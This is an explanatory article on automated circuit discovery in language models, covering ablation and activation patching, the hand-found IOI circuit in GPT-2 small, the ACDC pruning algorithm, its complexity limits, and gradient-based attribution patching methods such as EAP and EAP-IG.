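# Automated circuit discovery and AI agents that find, explain and edit model components

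## Circuits, ablation and activation patching

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Much of the work is a search for circuits, which are small parts of the network that each account for one behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand. They switched off parts of a model, watched how the output changed, and slowly narrowed the search. In automated circuit discovery, an algorithm does this search. Since 2024 researchers have also built investigator agents, which are AI models that plan experiments on another model, run them with tools, and report what the other model's parts do. Both approaches take their vocabulary and tests from the manual studies, the best known of which used GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019.

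### A transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would fit next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

The model keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and each of the model's 12 layers adds to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to the current token and each earlier one, reads mostly from the tokens with the most weight, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. An MLP layer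 works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, but the stream itself does no processing. What a head in layer 2 writes stays there unless a later component removes it, so a head in layer 9 can read it directly. The graph of a transformer therefore has an edge from each component to every later one, not only between neighbouring layers.

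GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, plus 12 MLP layers. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) adds the token input and the logits, and counts 158 nodes and roughly 32,000 edges. There are so many edges because each head has three separate inputs: the query (what the head looks for), the key (what each position offers as a match) and the value (the content the head moves). For example, a head in layer 9, counting from 0, can receive from the token input and from 13 parts in each of the nine earlier layers. That makes 118 senders and, over three inputs, 354 edges into a single head. The same count over the whole model gives 32,491 edges.

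A component is a part of the network that the researcher chooses to treat as one unit, usually a head or an MLP layer. An edge carries one component's output to a later component's input, and a circuit is a subgraph of components and edges that accounts for one behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five models with two to four billion parameters. These models have between 234 and 1,188 components if each head and MLP layer counts as one, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if the MLP layers are split into single neurons.

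Localisation means finding which components matter. Explaining what they do needs different evidence. If switching off head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) ruins a model's answers, the experiment shows that the answers depend on that head, but not whether the head copies a name, marks a position or does something else the answers rely on.

### Switching a component off

The standard test case is indirect-object identification (IOI), a small grammar task. One test sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and its correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. To test whether an attention head matters for this task, researchers ablate it by replacing its output with something uninformative and running the rest of the model as usual. There are three common replacements.

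Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which is simple but arbitrary. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that the researchers had to keep more components to maintain performance under zero ablation.

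Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues took that average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as Alice, Bob and Carol. The average keeps information that is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next, and removes information that varies, such as which name it should be.

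Corrupted-input ablation, also known as resample ablation or interchange intervention, replaces a component's output with the output the same component gave on another specific prompt. The usual argument for this method is that replacing the output with zeros or an average pushes the model into internal states that no real text would produce. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) adopts this argument from earlier work.

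Different ablation methods measure different things. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Researchers who want the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit to include the components that predict that a name comes next should use zero ablation, because it removes those components' contribution along with the rest. Mean ablation preserves that contribution, so it finds only the components that choose between the names.

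Miller and colleagues showed how the choice of ablation changes the correct circuit, using a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because researchers compiled it from a written program instead of training it. The model uses one of its edges only for token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Corrupted-input ablation preserves those positions, so the circuit can omit the edge, but zero ablation destroys them, so the circuit must include it. Conmy and colleagues had scored three search algorithms that used corrupted inputs against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three fell short. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, and had every algorithm work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

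Circuit scores also depend on the ablation method in real models. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), optimised IOI circuits had a loss of 0.264 under mean ablation and 1.779 under resample ablation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods that performed well with corrupted inputs did far worse with zeros. A claim that a circuit explains a behaviour is therefore incomplete unless it includes the ablation method used.

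### Patching one sentence

Activation patching uses corrupted inputs one component at a time. It needs two prompts:

- clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

The clean and corrupted prompts differ in one word, so any effect the experiment detects relates to that word. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. The first runs the model on the clean prompt and saves every component's output. The second runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the logits. The third uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one head's output with the value saved from the clean run. If the answer moves back towards "Mary", the clean prompt's answer, that head carries information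 that matters.

The numbers below are invented, for one imaginary head.

| Run | Logit of Mary | Logit of John | Logit difference | P(Mary) | P(John) | KL divergence from clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 11.5 | 15.0 | −3.5 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 2.2 |
| Patched | 13.4 | 14.8 | −1.4 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. To get a score for the head, researchers usually express the change as a share of the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

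(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.3

This one head restores 30% of the behaviour. Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads maps where the relevant information is. The figures in this example are invented. In the real GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 IOI sentences, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

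The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole output and not just two names. For every token *t* it takes the probability in the clean run and the logarithm of the ratio between the two runs, and adds up the products:

KL = Σ P_clean(*t*) × ln( P_clean(*t*) / P_patched(*t*) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the table, where the other tokens keep a combined probability of 0.32, patching lowers it from 2.2 to 1.0.

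Logit difference ignores a head that raises both names equally, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between them. But *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that logit difference can also rise when a patch damages the model, because the corrupted run puts a lot of weight on the wrong name and damage tends to reduce that weight. KL divergence penalises every departure from the original, including improvements, but it also tracks variation unrelated to the task. Zhang and Nanda advise against plain probability. GPT-2 small has a head, 11.10, that works against the right answer. In their corrupted runs, the right name already had a probability of only 0.03, so the head had almost no room to push it lower. The probability metric therefore failed to detect the head, while logit difference and KL divergence both detected it.

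The choice of corrupted prompt matters at least as much. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", as above, and measured the logit difference, they found only one of the three heads that write the name into the output. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, nearly every variant of the method found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend trying several corruptions.

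The procedure above, called denoising, restores clean activations in a corrupted run to test which components are sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Noising instead puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test which components are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that the two methods can find different components. In the first, component C works only if both A and B supply it with the right signal. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so noising finds A and denoising misses it. In the second, either A or B is enough for C. Restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, while corrupting A alone does nothing because B still supplies the signal, so denoising finds A and noising misses it. The IOI circuit is a real example of the second pattern.

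Patching a whole component changes what every later component receives from it. To test a single edge, a researcher sends the replaced value to only one chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues introduced a version of this called path patching, which holds the other heads at their original values to isolate the direct effect.

### A circuit found by hand

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output of GPT-2 small. They first identified the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that feed those, and so on towards the input. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

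| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each position which token came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that "John" has appeared already, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated subject ("S") |
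| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push the copied name down |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over copying if the name movers fail |

Patching only identified which heads belonged in the table. Wang and colleagues filled in the right-hand column with separate experiments. The name movers, for instance, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers fed these heads a name and simulated full attention to it, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is decent evidence that the name movers copy names in general, not just in IOI sentences.

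Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads took over. This is the either-or pattern from the toy circuits, and it means ablating an important component can make it look unimportant.

With everything outside it mean-ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. It can also be used to predict errors. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should make errors more likely. Wang and colleagues added a sentence in which Mary had a good day, and the error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. They concede that someone could have thought of this change without the circuit.

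The 87% score depends heavily on how the circuit is tested. Miller and colleagues re-scored the same circuit with other reasonable settings (edges instead of whole components, corrupted inputs instead of means, all token positions instead of selected ones) and got values from below 0% to above 100%. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues kept these running throughout, and the model cannot do the task when all of them after the first are knocked out.

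The number of heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, given as 26, depends on the question being asked. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) looks for the smallest set of heads sufficient for IOI at a threshold of 0.9. In GPT-2 small, that set is three of the four S-inhibition heads. No single head scores above 0.073, and no pair scores above 0.466. This result need not contradict the 26-head list, because restoring a bottleneck can restore a behaviour even when many other components upstream and downstream of it contribute.

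The IOI circuit is still the usual reference point. Both *ObserverBench* (2026) and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) use it to test new methods, the second because other researchers had already assigned roles to its heads.

### Three steps, and which of them automation replaces

Conmy and colleagues looked at how several such studies had proceeded and found a common workflow:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it, and a metric. For IOI these are the name sentences and the logit difference.
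2. Fix the graph, that is, decide whether the units are heads and MLP layers, single neurons or something else, and whether to separate token positions.
3. Prune. Patch away components and edges one after another, keeping only those the behaviour needs.

The third step, pruning edges, is laborious because each of the roughly 32,000 edges needs its own run of the model, and changing the prompts or metric means starting again. It is also the easiest step to automate, because by then someone has decided what counts as success. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm prunes edge by edge, as a person would. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once, other methods learn through training which edges to keep, and Khadka trains a single policy to prune across many behaviours. All of these methods automate only the third step, so people still choose the sentences,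 the corrupted versions and the units.

Automated circuit discovery produces a subgraph without labels. It gives the heads in the middle column of the table above and the edges between them, but not the labels in the right-hand column. Conmy and colleagues left the explanation to researchers and suggested automating it in further work. Khadka also automates only the search. Investigator agents are an attempt to automate the explanation by planning experiments on a component and describing what it does.

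Researchers often judge these tools by whether they recover circuits that people found earlier, but Conmy and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this test. Their version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, and they think hand-made circuits like it probably include some edges that do not belong and omit others that do.

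## Greedy pruning with ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, prunes edges greedily, never revisiting a decision about an edge. Besides the prompts and the graph, the user supplies a threshold τ (tau), which sets how much damage removing one edge may do.

### The algorithm

ACDC first runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores every activation. Then it prunes:

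```
kept = all edges in the graph
for each component v, from the output back to the input:
    for each edge e that enters v:
        trial = kept without e
        if KL(trial) - KL(kept) < τ:
            kept = trial
return kept
```

KL(S) is the average KL divergence between the full model's output on the clean prompts and the output of the subgraph S. Every edge outside S carries its stored corrupted value, so "removing" an edge means replacing its value with the corrupted one, which it keeps in all later tests.

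The threshold τ limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but it doesn't limit the total rise, so a search that removes 1,000 edges at τ = 0.01 could in principle end with a divergence of almost 10. If removing an edge lowers the divergence, ACDC always removes it. Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it receives can reach the output, so ACDC removes its incoming edges too.

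The following invented example uses a graph with five edges joining an input, a head A, a head B in a later layer, and an output. Each cell gives the divergence before and after the trial removal.

| Edge tested | τ = 0.10 | Decision | τ = 0.50 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 → 1.60 | keep | 0 → 1.60 | keep |
| A → output | 0 → 0.06 | remove | 0 → 0.06 | remove |
| A → B | 0.06 → 0.36 | keep | 0.06 → 0.36 | remove |
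| input → B | 0.06 → 0.90 | keep | 0.36 → 2.20 | keep |
| input → A | 0.06 → 0.36 | keep | 0.36 → 0.36 | remove |

With the low threshold, ACDC keeps four edges and ends with a divergence of 0.06. With the high threshold, it keeps only the path from the input through B to the output, and the divergence is 0.36. The two runs first differ at A → B, which only the low-threshold run keeps, and this changes the results of later tests. Corrupting input → B raises the divergence by 0.84 when A still sends B clean information, and by 1.84 when it doesn't. Removing input → A in the high-threshold run doesn't change the divergence because A has no outgoing edges left.

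### Recovering circuits that people had found

The main result is on a task called Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small is given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and continues with a two-digit number above 17. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had already traced this behaviour by hand, from early components that respond to the "17" to late ones that raise the logits of larger numbers. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 100 such sentences, with corrupted versions that do not rule out any two-digit ending. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

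This run produced no false positives, but it found only 68 of the 262 edges in the edge-by-edge version of the hand-made circuit, about a quarter. It was a single run at a threshold of 0.01585, and it used the task's own metric, the gap in probability between correct and incorrect years, instead of KL divergence.

A fairer test covers many thresholds. Conmy and colleagues treated each hand-made circuit as the correct answer and plotted the share of its edges that a method found against the share of other edges that the method wrongly included. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing.

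"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares ACDC with two older pruning methods, both adapted to use corrupted activations. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches components on or off, with a penalty for each one it keeps. Head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient-based score and keeps the top ones. The table gives the AUC for edges, first with KL divergence and then with each task's own metric.

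| Task | Metric | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-Than | KL | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | KL | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| IOI | task | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | task | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | task | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

With KL divergence, ACDC leads on all three tasks. Scoring by edges favours it somewhat, because the other two methods choose whole components and then keep every edge between them. But ACDC also leads when scored by components. On IOI, for example, it scores 0.880 and subnetwork probing scores 0.842.

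With the task metrics, ACDC comes last on IOI and Greater-Than. The 68-edge circuit is a good result from the Greater-Than setting, where ACDC's curve as a whole was poor, with an AUC of 0.461. The researchers deliberately joined the points on the curve in a pessimistic way, which lowers scores like this one, but subnetwork probing reached 0.812 under the same rule.

The docstring task shows that a circuit can closely match a hand-made one and still fail to reproduce the model's behavior. In this task, a four-layer attention-only model has to predict the next argument name in a Python function's docstring. The hand-made circuit has 37 edges, and ACDC found a very similar one with 34. The full model prefers the right name to the wrong ones by a mean logit difference of 0.48. Run alone, the hand-made circuit scores −1.6 and ACDC's scores −1.7, so both prefer a wrong name on average. At a much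 lower threshold, ACDC kept 258 of the model's 1,377 edges, and the difference rose to 0.58.

Conmy and colleagues also ran a comparison that doesn't require knowing the correct circuit. It tested induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". In a two-layer model with 305 edges, they measured KL divergence on held-out text against the number of edges kept. ACDC had a slight advantage for circuits of more than 20 edges. As a control, they ran the methods on "reset" networks, which should contain no circuit for the task. Head importance scoring and subnetwork probing were somewhat more likely than ACDC to find one anyway.

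Early evidence suggests that ACDC can also help with behaviours nobody has mapped. Another group used it to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" with the right pronoun. The circuit had an unexpected intermediate step between the name and the answer, at MLP layer 7 on the word "is", and this node had more incoming connections than any other.

### Threshold, order and backup heads

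On IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 in the circuit found by hand. It included neither of the negative name movers, the heads that make the correct name less likely. At a threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges and included both, along with heads that the manual study does not list, such as 9.2 and 11.11. ACDC has no criterion for choosing between these circuits.

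The negative heads are hard to find because removing them helps the model at the task. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference as the metric, ACDC did not recover these heads at any threshold. Removing the heads does change the KL divergence, but so little that ACDC recovered them only at very low thresholds.

The order of the tests matters too, because each removal changes the conditions for the next test. ACDC tests layers from last to first, but the user chooses the order of heads within a layer. Conmy and colleagues normally went from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. On the induction task they got better results with the reverse order, although a head's number within its layer is arbitrary.

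Backup heads show why order has this effect. Suppose that heads P and Q both send the right name to the output and that either is enough. With invented numbers and τ = 0.10, ACDC tests P first. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.02, because Q still supplies the name, and P's edge goes. When ACDC then tests Q, the divergence jumps from 0.02 to 1.50, and Q's edge stays. If Q comes first, the search keeps P instead. (Corrupting one head at a time in the full model would miss both. ACDC finds one of them only because the other is already corrupted.)

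The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour but is incomplete, so a researcher who relied on it could not disable the behaviour by ablating Q alone.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes a share. They show that the smallest faithful circuit contains every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. Dropping a backup head is therefore correct by ACDC's criterion, and a better search for small, faithful circuits would drop it too.

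Chen and colleagues therefore search twice, once with noising, as ACDC does, and once with denoising. The noising search recovers all inputs of AND and ADDER gates, and the denoising search recovers all inputs of OR and ADDER gates. Combining the results covers all three gate types and takes about twice the work of a single search. It also lets them label each edge. Edges kept only by the noising search belong to AND gates, those kept only by the denoising search belong to OR gates, and those kept by both belong to ADDER gates. If one search prunes harder than the other, some ADDER edges get the wrong label. In language models, they found that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, which fits the backup name movers in the IOI circuit.

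### Small, but not provably minimal

The Greater-Than circuit contains about 0.2% of the edges in GPT-2 small, but the search does not rule out a smaller circuit that performs as well. Checking every subgraph is infeasible because a graph with *n* edges has 2ⁿ of them.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether an algorithm could avoid this search. They studied MLPs, with single neurons as the units. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some circuit within a given size limit matches the full network's output on one given input. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists think none exists. Requiring the circuit to work on every input makes the problem harder still. The problem also remains hard when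 the network is shallow or when a circuit close to the smallest size is acceptable.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but interpret existing experiments as evidence against it. The proofs cover MLPs rather than whole transformers, but transformers contain MLPs, so the results are relevant to any search for circuits of neurons within those MLPs.

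ACDC makes one pass over the edges, so it runs in polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues therefore conclude that it is unlikely to solve the hard problem in general. They think it is well suited to an easier one, finding a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit works and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it, but any number of its other components may be unnecessary.

This is a lower bar because we can meet it by removing components one at a time in any order. The full network works and the empty one does not, so at some step a single removal must break a working circuit. The circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal. A binary search can find such a step in about 15 tests on a graph of 32,000 edges.

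A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how far a greedy search can end from the smallest circuit. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components whose outputs it combines with XOR (⊕), an operation in which two equal terms cancel:

| v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

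Components v₂ and v₃ cancel, v₄ and v₅ cancel, and v₆ adds nothing, so the output is always x₂. Component v₁ alone would give the same output. But a greedy search that starts from all six can remove only v₆. Removing any other component by itself changes the output, so the search stops at five components, whatever order it tries them in. To get further, it would have to remove v₂ and v₃ in one step.

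"Minimal" can therefore mean several things. No single component can be removed from the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together, leaving {v₁}. No component or group of components can be removed from {v₂, v₄}, yet it is twice the size of {v₁}. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeating the greedy pass until it removes nothing more guarantees only the weak property that no single component can be removed. This may also take a number of tests that grows with the square of the number of edges, and that square is around a billion for GPT-2 small.

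If adding components to a working circuit never broke it, one pass would be enough to get the stronger property that {v₂, v₄} has. There is little reason to expect this of language models. In a run of an early ACDC variant that maximised logit difference on IOI, the subgraph's score was as low as 1.5 at one point and as high as 5.0 at another. The hand-made circuit scores about 3.55. Adding a negative head back to a circuit can lower its score. The proofs also assume a fixed standard for what counts as a working circuit, while ACDC limits only how much the metric can rise at each step.

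Stronger guarantees are possible for small networks. Hadad and colleagues replaced the usual check on sampled inputs with a formal proof that the circuit stays close to the network over a continuous range of inputs. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, using proofs raised the search time from 0.3 seconds to about ten minutes per circuit. Of the circuits that passed the sampled check, only 19% stayed close to the network over the whole range. The proof tools do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

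### The cost of testing every edge

ACDC tests each edge separately, so the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Conmy and colleagues' IOI run on GPT-2 small, with 50 sentences, took eight minutes on an A100 graphics processor. It used a coarser graph that did not separate the query, key and value inputs of each head.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, left the search unchanged but reduced the compute needed for each test. Simply storing the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 cut ACDC's AUC on IOI from 0.98 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. Corrupting one edge often changes the activations only slightly, and rounding to 8 bits erases such small changes. The residual stream makes this worse, because it adds each head's small contribution to a much larger running sum.

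PAHQ (Per Attention Head Quantization) uses full 32-bit precision only where the test needs it, in the head that sends the edge being tested. The other heads run in 8 bits, and the rest of the model runs in a 16-bit format. Since ACDC tests edges in a known order, the program can load the next head's 32-bit weights while it computes the current test.

| IOI on GPT-2 small | Time (min:s) | Memory (GB) | AUC |
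|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, 32-bit | 99:18 | 6.23 | 0.98 |
| ACDC, 8-bit throughout | 27:47 | 4.15 | 0.53 |
| ACDC with PAHQ | 20:36 | 4.24 | 0.96 |

Most of the speedup comes from scheduling loading and computing to overlap. With mixed precision but without that overlap, the run took 94 minutes, barely less than the original. Accuracy fell more on the docstring task, where the AUC dropped from 0.95 to 0.89.

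PAHQ makes ACDC about five times faster on GPT-2 small but still runs the same number of tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues say that this speedup makes ACDC feasible for moderately larger models, but not for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Attribution patching avoids the separate tests.

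## Estimating every edge at once with attribution patching

ACDC is slow because it measures the effect of each edge with a separate run of the model. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges in three passes through the model. Nanda introduced it in *Attribution Patching* as a quick way to find hypotheses that researchers would then check with slower experiments.

### A straight-line estimate

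Take a metric L, such as the logit difference, and treat it as a function of one activation while the rest of the input stays fixed. The activation is *a* on the clean prompt and *a′* on the corrupted one. Activation patching measures L(*a′*) − L(*a*) by running the model with the replaced value. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function with a straight line that has the same value and slope at *a*:

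L(*a′*) ≈ L(*a*) + (*a′* − *a*) · ∇L(*a*)

Subtracting L(*a*) from both sides gives the estimate:

effect of patching ≈ (*a′* − *a*) · ∇L(*a*)

The gradient ∇L(*a*) lists how fast the metric changes with each number in the activation. The dot means multiplying each entry of the gradient by the change in the matching activation entry and adding the products. Suppose an activation has two entries, corruption changes them by −0.8 and +0.4, and the gradient is (2, −1). The estimate is (−0.8 × 2) + (0.4 × −1) = −2, so patching should lower the logit difference by about 2.

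This is fast because of backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a network is trained. A single backward pass computes the metric's gradient with respect to every activation in the model, and a forward pass on each prompt gives *a* and *a′*. Each estimate then takes one subtraction and one dot product.

Edges need only a small change to the formula. A component's input is the sum of what earlier components send it, so all edges into the same input share one gradient. The score for the edge from component *u* to component *v* is the change in *u*'s output times the gradient at *v*'s input:

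score(*u* → *v*) = (*z′ᵤ* − *zᵤ*) · ∇ᵥL

Nanda estimated how much compute attribution patching would save on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Patching every head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch large pieces first and split up only those that matter.

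### Edge attribution patching against ACDC

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) turned the edge formula into a search algorithm called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP averages each edge's absolute score over a set of prompt pairs, sorts the edges and keeps the top *k*. Changing the circuit size only requires choosing a different *k* from the same ranking, whereas ACDC has to search again for each new threshold.

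Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and the docstring task, using the hand-made circuits as the correct answers. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third.

This is surprising, since EAP only approximates the measurement that ACDC makes, and the approximation was poor. On the docstring task, EAP's estimates explained 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. The estimates can still rank edges usefully when their sizes are wrong. But the hand-made circuits are imperfect, so EAP's higher AUC is limited evidence that it finds better circuits. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC.

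EAP can't use KL divergence from the clean run as its metric. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. EAP therefore needs a task metric such as logit difference.

EAP also scores each edge while all the others keep their clean activations. If two heads can each compensate for the loss of the other, EAP can therefore rank both low, whereas ACDC keeps one of them.

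### Flat gradients

Attribution patching can be wrong when a patch moves an activation far, because the gradient describes the metric only near the clean activation. Suppose the metric is min(1, *a*), which rises with *a* up to 1 and then stays flat. The clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at *a* = 2 is 0, so the estimated effect is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, and the activation appears unimportant.

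Nanda's original version works in the other direction, patching clean activations into the corrupted run and taking the gradient there, but its estimate is still inaccurate. At *a* = 0 the gradient is 1, so the estimate is (2 − 0) × 1 = 2, twice the true effect of +1.

Integrated gradients, a method first used to score the inputs of a network, averages the gradient along the whole path between the two values. Here the gradient is 1 on the lower half of the path and 0 on the upper half. The average is 0.5, and (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which is the true effect. This isn't a coincidence, because adding up a function's slope along a path always gives the total change. In practice the program samples a few points, and their placement affects the answer:

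| Points sampled | Gradients | Average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (clean value only) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

The second row uses the end of each of five equal steps, and the third uses the middle of each of four. On smooth functions, doubling the number of steps cuts the error to about a quarter with midpoints and to about a half with endpoints, and both methods take the same compute for the same number of steps. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints for this reason.

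### EAP-IG, and why overlap can mislead

Following a separate path for every edge would bring back the heavy computation that attribution patching was meant to avoid. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) instead introduces EAP-IG, which mixes the token embeddings (the vectors that encode the tokens) of the clean and corrupted prompts. EAP-IG runs the model on five mixtures, from one-fifth clean to fully clean, and replaces the single gradient in EAP's formula with the average gradient across these runs. It still scores all edges together, in theory with about five times as much computation as EAP.

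Unlike the one-variable example, the shortcut is not exact, because all the activations inside the model change together and nonlinearly as the input changes. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates correlated better with the true patching effects than EAP's did, at above 0.8 on every task, though they were not consistently closer to the true values. For lists of up to about 50 edges, EAP-IG also generally included more of the truly important ones. It also works with KL divergence, since the gradient is not zero on a blended input.

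The main comparison used faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. A score of 1 matches the full model on clean prompts, and 0 matches its performance on corrupted ones. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, but the gap varied a lot:

- On Greater-Than, EAP-IG led by about 0.1 for small circuits.
- On Capital–Country ("Tirana, the capital of" should continue with "Albania"), it led by at least 0.2 at every size.
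- On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the token input to the first MLP layer, which is essential for this task.
- On IOI with logit difference, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from true patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

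EAP's circuits shared many components with the hand-made ones but were not always faithful.

Hanna and colleagues also ran circuits on each other's tasks. They compared Capital–Country with hypernymy, in which "diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems". The two circuits had an overlap of 0.58 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital–Country, but the Capital–Country circuit had only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86), mainly because circuits with almost no overlap fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. At intermediate overlap, faithfulness depends heavily on which parts the circuits share, since losing one essential edge can break a circuit.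 The AUC scores for ACDC and EAP measure only overlap, so they have the same weakness.

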